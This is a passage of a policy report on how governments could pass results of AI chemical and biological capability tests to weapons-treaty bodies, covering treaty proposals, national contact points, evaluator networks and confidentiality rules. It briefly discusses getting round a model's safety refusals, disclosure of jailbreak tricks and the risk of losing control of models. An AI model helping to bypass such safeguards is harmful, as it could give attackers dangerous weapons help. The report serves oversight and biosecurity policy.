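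These gaps arose because governments wrote the biological weapons agreements to address state programmes, in which military scientists grew pathogens in secure facilities (Institute for National Strategic Studies, *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*). Much of the relevant capability is now in universities, start-ups and contract laboratories. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) calls the international arrangements for biosecurity "outdated, underpowered, and under-resourced".

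This is a serious problem for Sofi's proposal, because developers test most thoroughly for pandemic risks. The OPCW could in principle receive the few chemical results, but no international body would receive the larger number of biological ones. A government that wanted to require developers to disclose biological results would have to name a domestic recipient, most obviously its own AI safety institute.

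### A new treaty with audits by safety institutes

Instead of attaching AI tests to the weapons treaties, governments could negotiate a treaty on AI itself. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, review earlier proposals of this kind and offer their own, a "conditional AI safety treaty". A developer could build a very large model only on condition that auditors remained satisfied with it. The main steps would be as follows:

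1. AI safety institutes set a threshold for the amount of computation used in training, and revise it as the technology changes.
2. Once a model exceeds the threshold, an institute or another public body evaluates and red-teams it at intervals during development, with access to its inner workings.
3. The institutes judge whether the risk of losing control of the model, of other malfunctions or of malicious use is acceptable.
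4. If it is not, the governments that have joined the treaty ensure that development pauses.

Accredited private firms would audit the developer's security and management. Governments would check compliance by tracking AI chips, looking for unknown data centres and carrying out inspections. The treaty would ideally cover both military and civilian models. Scholefield and colleagues say it could not work without the United States and China.

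Weapons evaluations would belong under malicious use. At each interval, an institute could apply an if–then rule of the kind the Paris workshop favoured. Scholefield and colleagues set no figure for such a rule and acknowledge that the science of evaluation is immature. They cite the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. Righetti recommends working backwards from results that would convince policymakers, such as those of a randomised trial with non-experts. Such a trial can take months, so the treaty would have to specify whether development continues in the meantime.

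Another difficulty is who should audit the models. Scholefield and colleagues expect that institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on their own country's models, and that other institutes would have to recognise the results. China would then have to trust an American institute's finding that an American model was safe, and vice versa. The OPCW avoids this problem in the chemical industry by sending international inspectors. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international institution might carry out the treaty's inspections for the same reason, but they leave the model audits to the institutes. They cite the OPCW as a precedent but propose no role for it or the ISU.

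The computing threshold could also let dangerous models through. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review would start regulating at between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ operations, a 10,000-fold range. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵, and California and New York chose 10²⁶. More efficient methods reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability, so a leading model can fall below a fixed threshold, and under the two state laws its developer would then not have to report on it. Specialised biological design tools generally need far less computation than chatbots, so all but the lowest thresholds would miss most of them.

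### Lewis's case against an agreement

Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, thinks a negotiated agreement on AI and biological weapons is unrealistic. He wrote for the Center for European Policy Analysis, an American think tank, in August 2026, after American researchers used AI to design new viruses. The viruses attack only bacteria, but the news led to more calls for international rules. Lewis says that governments currently have little interest in formal agreements, and that the United States has lost the habit of negotiating them with its opponents. He sets three conditions for success.

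The parties must first perceive the same threat. The Cuban missile crisis led to a generation of arms agreements because American and Soviet leaders remembered the Second World War and feared a nuclear war.

They must also agree that the risk needs action. Lewis sees no sign that Russia or China agrees. China has expressed concern about AI as a weapon but seems to believe it can manage the danger without pausing development. American export controls cannot replace an agreement, and technical safeguards still need every party's political consent. Domestic legislation helps only if it makes American proposals more credible.

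The last condition is that few parties take part in the talks, because each additional participant makes a meaningful agreement harder to reach. Lewis therefore rules out starting at the United Nations. Washington will be tempted to negotiate with Beijing alone, as it once did with Moscow, but Russia, Europe and perhaps India will want to take part. He would not let company leaders participate as equals, because their presence "risks turning negotiations into seminars". The leaders of the major nuclear powers have to support the agreement, and an agreement without China would have limited value. Yet China might join mainly to slow American progress. Lewis says that in past talks on conventional arms, China proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own.

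Biological weapons pose further obstacles because the equipment that can produce them also has peaceful uses. Negotiators once considered restricting breweries for this reason. Verification from a distance is also unreliable without consent. Lewis cites the American bombing of a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan in 1998, which was based on satellite images and soil samples. The suspicion concerned an ingredient of the nerve agent VX, a chemical weapon, but the example still supports his point. He also considers the danger from biological weapons smaller than many people fear. They are easy to make but unpredictable and hard to deploy, and they may infect the attacker. AI makes sophisticated ones easier to design but doesn't remove those difficulties.

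### How strong the objection is

Nobody appears to have answered Lewis directly, but other writers dispute parts of his case. Jack Goldsmith, a specialist in AI governance at the University of Technology Sydney, argues in a policy brief for the Pacific Forum that the United States and China both have an interest in managing the biological risks of openly available models. A terrorist can download a Chinese model as easily as an American one and use it against either country. That is a good reason to cooperate, though Lewis could reply that two governments can share an interest without recognising it. The think tank CNAS (2026) gives Lewis some support. It considers military AI the most tractable subject for talks between Washington and Beijing, and says distrust over COVID-19 complicates any discussion of AI misuse. Still, Lewis wrote shortly before Xi Jinping's September visit to the United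 States, and the two governments have talked more about AI since then.

A president's personal interest could supply the leadership that Lewis thinks is missing. In December 2025, Fluegel urged the BWC's members, in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, to spend less time analysing Donald Trump's proposal on AI and verification and more time using the political opening it had created. But Trump proposed using AI to enforce the bioweapons ban, which doesn't show that the US government would accept limits on American models.

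Lewis understates the threat. He writes that biological weapons have been used only in a salad bar and a subway car, but Japan spread plague in China during the Second World War, and letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001. He is right that such weapons are hard to use well, but a murderer who doesn't care about catching the disease or who else it infects has fewer reasons to hold back than an army does.

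The CWC counts partly against his third condition. About 40 states negotiated it in a UN-linked forum, chemical equipment also has peaceful uses, and the treaty now has 193 members and regular inspections. But the talks took more than a decade, and a 1990 deal between Washington and Moscow helped them, which also fits his view that the main rivals have to act first.

His objection is strongest against the conditional treaty, which needs American and Chinese consent, intrusive verification and a willingness to stop development. It is much weaker against compulsory reporting, because a country can pass a reporting law without negotiating with anyone, and its officials would benefit from the results whatever China did. Some checks on foreign developers also need no consent, since outsiders can already test China's open-weight models.

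## National contact points and joint groups of evaluators

Several proposals let each government decide what it shares and with whom, so they need no new treaty and little new law. They assume that a government might choose to pass on a warning even if it would never accept a duty to report its developers' tests. Organisations in countries that rarely agree in Geneva have supported these proposals.

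### One office in each government

The clearest example is a list of 20 measures in INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025). INHR is an American-registered organisation with a branch in Geneva. Together with CNAS, it hosts an unofficial dialogue, mostly about military AI, between retired generals, diplomats and other specialists from 13 countries, including the United States, China, Russia and India. The dialogue's group on AI and biology formed in May 2024 and met through 2025 in Geneva, Shanghai and online.

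Fourteen organisations endorsed the list, including INHR, Tianjin University's biosecurity centre, a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, St Petersburg State University, the United Services Institution of India and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. CNAS staff helped draft it, but CNAS has a policy of not endorsing such documents. None of the 14 can commit a government, but a Russian state university and a Chinese state laboratory would probably not have endorsed something their governments strongly opposed.

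Four of the recommendations could help connect the testers with the treaties:

- **Recommendation 13** asks each government to name one institution as its technical contact on AI and biology at home, between its national security agencies, its disease control agencies and its AI safety institute.
- **Recommendation 17** asks governments to consider creating a way to give BWC members expert support on the weapons hazards of AI and other new technologies.
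- **Recommendation 19** asks each government to name an official technical contact for dealing with other governments.
- **Recommendation 20** asks governments to share information about AI-related biological threats routinely, in support of counter-terrorism.

One office could do both contact jobs. If AISI found that a freely downloadable model helped novices complete a difficult step in growing a virus, it would tell the British contact point. That office would ask health officials how much the step mattered and intelligence officials whether anyone was attempting it. It might then send a short warning to its counterparts in India and China, who would decide which of their own agencies needed to know. Without such a system, the British official would have to work out whom to call, and many countries would have nobody assigned to receive the warning.

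National contact points would be a modest improvement, but they would require few resources. A country doesn't need AI testers to have one, only an official who can understand a warning and get it to the right ministry. Choosing the office could be awkward. An intelligence agency would know the most about the threats but probably share the least. A health ministry could talk freely to foreign colleagues but might not understand an uplift study. Britain could simply choose AISI. The American centre could serve too, although its instructions to guard against foreign regulation might make it cautious. China's equivalent is a loose network of research organisations, so the government would probably have to pick a ministry.

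INHR does not ask the contact points to tell the ISU or the OPCW anything. In recommendation 17, the only one that mentions the BWC, INHR asks governments to "consider" something the BWC's members were already negotiating, so a government can agree and do nothing new. The emphasis on terrorism in recommendation 20 probably made agreement easier, because no government has to accuse another. But it leaves out secret state programmes, which the BWC's members have historically worried about most.

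Chemical weapons get even less attention. The heading above recommendations 17 to 20 refers to chemical and biological threats, but the recommendations cover only biology. This is a missed opportunity, because every CWC member is supposed to have a National Authority. A government could add AI to the duties of that office, whose staff already know whom to contact at the OPCW.

### A common way to report biological tests

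A warning from abroad is hard to use if the recipient cannot tell how the testers reached their result. To work on this problem, NTI and Concordia AI have set up the AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice, with technical input from SecureBio, an American biosecurity non-profit. NTI says the group will bring together experts from organisations in China, the EU, Britain and the United States that develop or run biological capability evaluations. NTI did not name them in its announcement, so it is unclear whether any government institute will take part.

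The group will start by comparing evaluation methods that are already public. It wants to establish what the tests measure, when results from different places can be compared, and how far a finding about a model's abilities supports a conclusion about biological risk. It will also examine how much evidence different organisations require before they act. It plans to produce shared terminology, a minimum standard for reporting results, and a list of research priorities, all of them voluntary and public.

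The reporting standard would probably be the most useful to diplomats. One institute might give a model a single attempt at each question and report a score of 40 per cent, while another might give the same model a search tool and ten attempts and report 65 per cent. A delegate who saw only the scores could conclude that the second institute had found a more dangerous model. The standard would presumably require both institutes to state the number of attempts and the tools allowed, which would prevent this confusion.

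The idea follows naturally from NTI's earlier work. Teran, writing for NTI, described the first meeting, in October 2024, of another NTI expert group, which covers horizon scanning, risk assessment and evaluations. Participants wanted standardised ways to evaluate models, and in particular to develop and share mechanisms for third-party evaluation. The new group has a narrower task and is more likely to finish it. Because it works from published methods, its members should not need to exchange secret questions or ask developers for permission.

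NTI lists developers, governments and outside evaluators as the users of this work, but not treaty bodies. The ISU could download the finished standard like anyone else, and NTI could easily present it in Geneva, since it has briefed BWC delegates before. A future science panel could ask any government that submitted a test result to follow the standard. The main gap is in membership, because most of the people who do this work are in four jurisdictions, and the BWC's members in Africa, Latin America and most of Asia would receive a standard that others had written.

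### The network of safety institutes

Governments have their own group of evaluators, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. Britain became its coordinator at the same time, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025). Its ten members are still Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States.

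The network mostly works on methods. Its members met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first joint guidance, which advises outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, getting the best performance out of a model, making results comparable and keeping records. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) also describes papers by individual members. The Canadian institute wants evaluators to be open about their methods but to withhold sensitive chemical and biological details. The French institute advises evaluators with limited resources to decide first who will use a result and which decision it could change. This is good advice, but it is hard to apply to a treaty body. BWC delegates do not approve or reject models, so an institute would struggle to say what they should do differently after seeing a score.

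In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, written before the network first met, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) suggested three levels of membership so that the network could grow without sharing everything with every member.

| Level | Who would qualify | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Countries with an established institute or equivalent | Vote, lead working groups and use all shared resources |
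| Associate | Countries whose governments are just starting to work on AI safety | Join working groups and use some shared resources, without a vote |
| Observer | Other countries, international organisations, universities and companies | Advise on particular projects |

The paper offers two ways to include China. The Chinese government could become an associate member, which would allow cooperation on shared interests only. Britain did something similar at its 2023 AI summit, where Chinese officials attended only some of the meetings. Alternatively, the network could admit Chinese institutions as observers, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory or the China Academy for Information and Communications Technology, a ministry think tank that runs its own AI tests. Adan and colleagues thought temporary project groups would suit such partners best, because a failed collaboration would end with the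 project.

An observer seat would suit the OPCW for the same reasons. Its chemists could help a project group choose proxy tasks, and the institutes would not have to show them any results. The ISU could take a seat too, but it would have to spare one of its four staff.

Neither Chinese option has been adopted, and political agreement has since become harder. The American institute said through NIST (2026) that it would use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests". In July 2026, 29 countries founded a rival body in Shanghai, the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which had 38 members a month later. ChinaTechNews.com's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026) reports that Washington was drafting a letter to tell 35 governments that they could not belong to both camps. If Washington sends the letter, countries in the middle may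 find it politically risky to join even a technical group.

The network would therefore be an awkward partner for treaties that nearly every country has joined. Even counting all 27 EU countries, it covers fewer than a fifth of either treaty's members. Its only African member is Kenya, and it has no members from Latin America or the Middle East. Delegates from Russia or Iran could dismiss a joint briefing by the network as the view of the United States and its friends. The network can still help individual governments prepare what they say in Geneva and The Hague. It should also limit what its own members share with each other. Adan and colleagues advise keeping methods for testing national security risks among institutes whose governments already exchange intelligence.

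Poorer countries could take part in other ways. Adan and colleagues mention regional institutes, which would spare each country the expense of building its own, and joint funding for members that could not otherwise afford to join a project. An African regional institute, for example, could run the network's published tests on open-weight models and advise several BWC delegations at once, giving them a technical opinion from people who worked for them.

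### The Global Partnership

The Global Partnership Against the Spread of Weapons and Materials of Mass Destruction is a G7-led group that funds practical projects, such as securing laboratories and tracking chemical shipments. It has 31 members, which do not include China. Its officials, unlike those in the institutes' network, already deal with the weapons treaties.

In June 2025 Canada, which held the presidency that year, brought weapons specialists and technology companies together for three days at Wilton Park, a British conference centre. Wilton Park's *The Good, the Bad, and the Actionable* (2025) records proposals for a permanent community of experts, regular reviews of new technology and a risk framework with two parts. One part would set the Partnership's priorities. The other would help technology companies assess their products, and international organisations would help introduce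 it. Participants also suggested that the Partnership send treaty bodies open letters with questions about new technologies and sponsor side events at their meetings.

An open letter could usefully ask the OPCW's Director-General how the organisation would judge a developer's statement that a new model might help with chemical weapons. This would give the OPCW a reason to work out its answer before a real case arose. Thirty-one governments could send such a letter without a vote at the OPCW, though the OPCW would not have to reply.

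Workshop participants thought that lending staff between organisations had been useful in earlier efforts to bring police and public health specialists into this field. The Partnership could pay for an evaluator to spend six months at the ISU, which would help that office more than another report. The workshop did not propose this, and its discussion of AI safety institutes was brief and partly wrong. The workshop's report describes them as designed to compel companies to share information with governments, but the British and American institutes depend on voluntary agreements. The report is also a rapporteur's summary and does not commit the Partnership to anything.

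### Sovereignty and the right to technology

Because institutes speak for governments, a finding about a rival country's model is especially sensitive. If the American centre told BWC delegates that a Chinese model such as GLM-5.2 gave dangerous help, Beijing might reasonably ask why it had not been told first, and whether Washington wanted to protect Americans or American companies. A contact point would at least allow a private warning. China's government has made "digital sovereignty" a theme of its diplomacy, and in July 2026 it told a UN meeting that countries have the right to choose how they develop digital technology.

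States are just as protective of their right to judge compliance. The BWC has no inspectors, so each member decides for itself whether it believes the others, and a member with a complaint can take it to the UN Security Council. In 2022 Russia became the first member to do so, alleging that American-supported public health laboratories in Ukraine violated the ban. Ukraine and the United States replied that the work was legitimate and that they had documented it publicly for years, as *BWC Article X* (2025) recounts. Governments can learn from this case that openness does not prevent an accusation and may supply material for one. An official deciding whether to share worrying test results for a domestic biological design tool would have to consider that.

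The oldest objection rests on Article X, which gives BWC members the right to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and scientific information for peaceful purposes. It also says that members must carry out the treaty without hampering one another's economic or technological development. Many developing countries gave up a kind of weapon expecting help with biology in return.

Some members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) complain that they get too little help and that export controls and sanctions block much of what they try to buy. In the talks on a BWC protocol that collapsed in 2001, some complained of discrimination by the Australia Group, in which mostly rich countries coordinate their controls on chemical and biological exports. A few wanted to end all restrictions on trade between the treaty's members. Cuba, Iran and Venezuela now make the argument most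 forcefully. They say that American sanctions in particular violate Article X of the treaty by keeping out medical supplies and damaging public health.

The exporting countries reply that they already run many cooperation projects and do not stop legitimate transfers. They also point to the treaty's ban on helping anyone acquire a biological weapon. An exporting government would share the blame if it shipped equipment to a secret programme, so it wants to decide on each sale itself. Even during the protocol talks, most delegations accepted that export controls had some value. They disagreed about whether each country should decide alone, and whether anyone should be able to overrule it.

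That dispute has mostly concerned laboratory goods and sanctions, but AI test results could easily become part of it. If an institute reported that a protein design tool could help someone make a toxin more dangerous, an exporting government could use the report to deny the tool to scientists in Iran or Cuba, including those working on vaccines. This fear is realistic, because INHR's list asks governments not only to share threat information but also to consider limiting open access to the weights of some models trained on sensitive biological data. There may be good reasons for such a limit, but countries without their own developers would lose the most.

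Several remedies could reduce the problem:

- **A narrow scope.** INHR limits its recommendations to risks that could cause very severe harm with global impact. A government that shared only findings of that kind would give others fewer excuses to restrict ordinary research tools.
- **Help alongside the warning.** Canada and the Philippines proposed a 20-member steering group and a voluntary fund for cooperation under the BWC. The fund could pay to fix a weakness that an AI finding had revealed.
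- **Confidential requests.** The BWC already has a database in which anyone can see offers of assistance but only members can see requests, partly so that countries do not advertise their weaknesses. A country that received an AI warning could use it to ask for help.
- **A way to challenge refusals.** Some delegations in the protocol talks wanted a body that could rule on denied transfers.

An appeals body would address the fear most directly, but exporting countries are very unlikely to accept one. Most recent proposals for the cooperation mechanism leave out an appeals body and concentrate on arranging assistance. A compromise might require governments that refuse a transfer because of an AI finding to give the buyer a summary of it. The buyer could then fix the weakness and apply again, or show that the test did not apply to its laboratory. Security agencies would object to some summaries,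 and governments could still refuse a transfer without explanation.

Members also need to use the assistance schemes more to make them convincing. By 2024, only 12 countries, the EU and the Global Partnership had submitted reports on their cooperation under Article X. A developing country has little reason to trust that help will follow a warning if most members do not report the help they give.

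### Government offers since 2025

The United States made the most prominent offer. At the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025, Donald Trump said his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". According to a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2025), this was a striking change after decades of vague American statements on verification, and Russia called the proposal "brilliant".

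The United States published no plan afterwards and sent the Working Group no paper on the subject that December. It held a side event instead. *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a post on The Trench, a blog whose author has attended BWC meetings for 29 years, describes the event in detail. Under Secretary DiNanno suggested that AI could help countries complete their yearly reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and improve the screening of DNA orders. He mentioned verification only at the end, without connecting it to AI. The speakers avoided an NGO representative's questions about how to prepare AI for verification and keep people's confidence in it. The State Department's industry panel the following February appears to have produced no detailed plan either.

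AI safety institutes would be well suited to testing a system that might accuse a country of violating a treaty. Before any country accepted such a system, someone would have to measure how often it raised false alarms, and evaluators from several countries could do this together. But they would have to agree on the correct answer for each test case, which would reopen the argument over who judges compliance.

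The second offer involved only the United States and China. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) points out that the summit itself ended without a formal AI agreement. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House says "super intelligence" where Beijing says "AI".

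The channel resembles the contact points between governments that INHR recommended, but is limited to the two countries with the most advanced developers. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would have to tell the other. In mid-November, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that either side should be able to promptly warn the other of a serious incident involving its own models. It was still not publicly known who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). As under California's law, a worrying test result might not count as an incident.

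In *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, Goldsmith (2026) says American intelligence agencies should watch open-source communities and the dark web for people collaborating on harmful biological models, and he does not rule out sharing what they find with China. Both countries could act on such a warning without disclosing how their own developers' models had performed.

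Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain the technology (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Their disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). It is unclear whether the dialogue's own November session took place. Neither government appears to have proposed that the ISU or the OPCW receive warnings sent through the channel.

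## What a test result can reveal, and to whom

A government that wanted to warn a treaty body about an AI model would have to decide how much of the test record to send. Delegates can do little with the conclusion alone, but the full record could help someone make a weapon.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether a model helped people with little scientific training to plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks. The researchers were from Amazon and Nemesys Insights, which supplied the weapons expertise.

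### How the Amazon study worked

For the chemical and biological parts, the researchers recruited people who had passed at least one college-level course in a relevant subject but had no degree in it. Each participant played an imaginary attacker with an assigned weapon and target, and wrote a plan. In every scenario, the attacker aimed to cause at least 100 casualties. Nobody made anything, and carrying out a plan to check it would have been illegal, so the results depend on specialists' estimates of what would have worked.

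The participants worked in three groups:

- The crossover group planned without the model on the first day and revised their plans with it on the second.
- The control group planned without the model for one day.
- The treatment group planned with the model for one day.

People without the model could search the internet. Specialists then graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. They scored each stage for accuracy and completeness on an 11-point scale, and estimated the chances that each stage and the whole attack would succeed.

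Gupta and colleagues tested whether the model helped people write a plan from scratch by comparing the treatment group with everyone who had planned without the model on the first day. They tested whether it helped people improve a plan by comparing the crossover group's second-day scores with its first-day scores. They counted a difference as "material" only if it was statistically significant and large enough to matter.

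Radiological weapons were the only field in which the tests confirmed that the model gave novices a material advantage over a search engine. Yet in every field, some of the instructions in the model-assisted plans rated as highly as an expert's. A delegate who asked whether the model could help with a biological weapon could therefore be told truthfully either that it sometimes gave expert-quality instructions or that it gave novices no confirmed advantage over a search engine.

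### Four levels of detail

No institute or treaty body appears to have published rules for which audiences should see which parts of such a result, so the division below is this report's own analysis of how it could be done.

| Level of detail | What a delegate could do with it | What an attacker or rival state could learn | Widest suitable audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend and confidence | Decide whether the subject belongs on the agenda | Which kind of weapon the model helps with most | Public plenary |
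| Score against an expert baseline | Compare models, or check one against an agreed threshold | Which model to use, and how far ahead its developer is | Public plenary if the model is already on sale, otherwise a closed panel |
| Test design and where the model failed | Ask an expert whether the conclusion is sound | Which steps the testers think are hardest, and where the model's help runs out | Public for the general design; OPCW staff under secrecy rules for chemical results at each stage |
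| Prompts and transcripts | Almost nothing | Usable instructions and ways around the safeguards | Cleared officials of allied states who need them to fix a problem |

A statement of trend and confidence can mislead delegates if it gives only the finding "no confirmed uplift". Suppose that 50 people plan with a model and 50 without, and that graders mark the plans out of 100. The marks in each group have a standard deviation of 20 points. If the people with the model average five points more, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about minus 3 to plus 13. Delegates need to know that the researchers could not confirm any uplift and also that they could not rule out an uplift of 13 points.

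One study also can't show a trend. Gupta and colleagues describe an earlier RAND exercise in which 15 teams planned biological attacks, some with the AI models of summer 2023 and some with only the internet. The difference between the two groups had a p-value of 0.64, meaning that if the models had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 64 per cent of the time. Two such results three years apart don't establish that nothing changed, because 15 teams could have revealed only a very large effect and the two studies used different methods. To report a trend, an institute would have to repeat the same test on successive models.

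Even the headline reveals which kind of weapon the model helped with most. Amazon accepted the risk of disclosing this. It tested the model before release and used the findings to decide on safeguards, so the public version may behave differently from the one tested.

Test scores are easy to misquote. At an AI summit in India in February 2026, a speaker told a panel that OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed expert virologists "by 94%", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Advancing Scientific AI with Safety Ethics and Responsibility* (2026). In the 2025 test, o3 beat 94 per cent of the virologists. It answered 43.8 per cent of the laboratory troubleshooting questions correctly, while the virologists averaged 22.1 per cent. A delegate who repeated the speaker's claim would misstate the size of the gap, and neither the claim nor the correct results show whether a novice could have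 used the answers.

The general design is worth publishing because it lets readers find weaknesses they couldn't see from a score. In the Amazon study, the crossover group revised its plans with both the model and an extra day. No group revised without the model, so any improvement could have come partly from the extra time. An expert advising a delegation could spot this in minutes, without learning anything about weapons.

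If a table of results for each stage showed that novices using the model did well at every stage but one, an attacker would know which stage needed human help. A rival government would learn from the table how the testers' advisers think weapons programmes fail. The OPCW's chemists could use it to judge whether the test measured the right things, which is a good reason to let a few of them see it.

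Transcripts can show whether a model failed a test because it lacked the ability or because it refused. The difference matters to delegates because if the model refused, someone who got round its safeguards might obtain much more dangerous results. Delegates don't need to read the transcripts themselves, since someone they trust can read a sample and tell them.

### Information hazards, state secrets and commercial secrets

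Officials and companies may withhold this material for three different reasons, though they often call all of it "sensitive". Each reason protects a different party and lasts for a different length of time.

An information hazard can hurt the public no matter who owns the information. In its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry association, also warns of attention hazards, where a report raises awareness of how to misuse AI even if it contains no instructions. A trick for getting past a safeguard is much less dangerous once the developer has blocked it, and the forum suggests sharing such findings more widely after the repair or after a set period, such as 12 months. Waiting does not help when people have already downloaded the model, because old copies stay vulnerable, and it does not make a correct laboratory method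 any less useful to an attacker.

State secrecy protects what a government knows and how it learned it. If intelligence officers help write a test question, the question may be secret even if the model answers it badly, because it shows which steps the government considers important. In most countries, an official who showed it to treaty delegates without authorisation would be committing a crime. American law treats nuclear weapon design information as classified from the moment anyone creates it, including a private company. Somebody would therefore have to separate the nuclear part of a study like Amazon's from the rest before sending detailed results to Geneva or The Hague.

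Commercial secrets, which protect a company from its competitors, include training data, the abilities of unreleased models, and the methods testers use to get the best performance out of a model. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of such a method. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their products. A rival that learned a newer technique from a shared test could use it to improve its own models. Much of this secrecy loses its value within months, and a government can reasonably decide that the public interest outweighs what remains.

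Bucknall and colleagues identify two more risks of sharing tests. An actor trying to build a model with dangerous abilities could use a good test of them to measure its progress. In a joint exercise, a partner may also gain access to the testing systems or the model itself, and could tamper with them. They therefore consider evaluations harder for rivals to cooperate on than shared protocols or research on verification. Tests of less sensitive abilities, such as a tendency to produce false or biased content, would carry much less risk, they write. Starting with those tests would be sensible for a first project between China and the United States, but it wouldn't help the weapons treaties, which need the sensitive tests.

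The three reasons often apply to the same page. A company can be right to withhold details of a weak safeguard as an information hazard and also be glad to avoid the embarrassment of publishing them. One modest remedy would be to label every deletion with its reason and a review date. A delegate who saw "commercial, until the model's release" would know to ask again in a few months, while one who saw "information hazard, no review date" could ask for an independent opinion.

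### The OPCW's confidentiality rules

The CWC has an annex on confidentiality, largely because chemical companies feared that inspectors would leave with their trade secrets. The annex lets member states designate the information they supply as confidential. The OPCW may ask for only the minimum information it needs, and its staff may see confidential material only if their work requires it. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. The Director-General must investigate suspected breaches, and a 20-person Confidentiality Commission settles disputes between members or between a member and the organisation.

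The members adopted a separate policy that sets three levels of classification. "OPCW Restricted" is for information whose disclosure would harm the treaty's work or the interests of a member or a company. "OPCW Protected" is used when the harm would be substantial, and "OPCW Highly Protected" when it would be serious. The policy covers commercial as well as national security interests.

These rules could probably cover the results of chemical tests of AI models, but a government would have to send them, and it would need an assurance that the OPCW would not pass them on. Members are entitled to much of the information they need to judge each other's compliance, including declarations. A volunteered AI result is not a declaration, so the OPCW should not have to circulate it, but no one appears to have tested this interpretation. The government should settle the question with the Director-General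 before sending a result.

A score for an unreleased model might fit the Restricted level. Results for each stage would belong under Protected or Highly Protected, depending on how much help the model gave. The definitions of these levels suit commercial and state secrets better than information hazards, because they mainly concern damage to the treaty, a member or a company. A document that helped a terrorist make a nerve agent would surely count as seriously damaging to the treaty's aims, but its owner's consent to release it would not make it safe. The OPCW would need an extra rule that consent is not enough to release such a document.

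The practical objection to giving the OPCW test results is that they could be stolen. In April 2018 Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers outside its headquarters with equipment for breaking into its wireless network. The organisation was then working on the Salisbury poisoning, which involved a Novichok nerve agent. A file on the chemical abilities of an unreleased American model would also be an attractive target. The OPCW also employs people from many countries, including some whose governments distrust each other, and an employee might break a secrecy agreement under pressure from their own country's intelligence service.

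The annex already lets inspectors leave the most sensitive plans and photographs locked up at the site they have inspected. An AI safety institute could do the same with test records. Two OPCW chemists might visit AISI in London, read the stage-by-stage results in a secure room, and take home only an agreed note on whether the test was realistic. The OPCW would get the judgement it needed and hold almost nothing a hacker could steal. But the visit would depend on an invitation, and the institute could still choose which records to show.

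### What the ISU has instead

The BWC has no confidentiality annex. The ISU is part of the UN Secretariat and follows the UN's general rules, which let staff mark documents "confidential" or "strictly confidential", including those that outsiders supply in confidence. These rules suit diplomatic correspondence, but they don't give a company or an institute a treaty right to protection or a commission to complain to.

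A member's yearly report goes to all the other members, so a government should send the ISU only what every member may read. For the Amazon study, that would mean the main finding, the scores for models already on sale and the study's general design.

The proposed science panel, which would meet in private, might be able to see a little more. But the October 2025 draft does not give it a secrecy system like the OPCW's, and private meetings protect frank discussion better than they protect documents. An evaluator could tell the panel roughly how an unreleased model compared with experts without leaving the figures behind.

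No international body is set up to receive the most detailed biological results, except those on toxins, which the OPCW could examine. Governments would have to share the rest directly with allies, and most BWC members would receive only a second-hand summary.

### Standard reporting formats

Some of the mistrust comes from poor reporting, which is easier to fix than secrecy. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard that developers can use as a checklist when they publish test results. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The current version covers chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Its criteria include how a test relates to a real threat, how testers graded it, how hard they tried to get good answers from the model, and how people did on the same questions.

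Tom Reed (2025) and two co-authors used STREAM to compare three of the most detailed company reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each report had useful details that the others lacked. All three were weak on examples of test material and on the conditions under which the model worked. These gaps aren't surprising, since the examples may be information hazards and the conditions may be commercial secrets. A checklist can't remove those reasons for withholding information, but it can require a company to say that something is missing.

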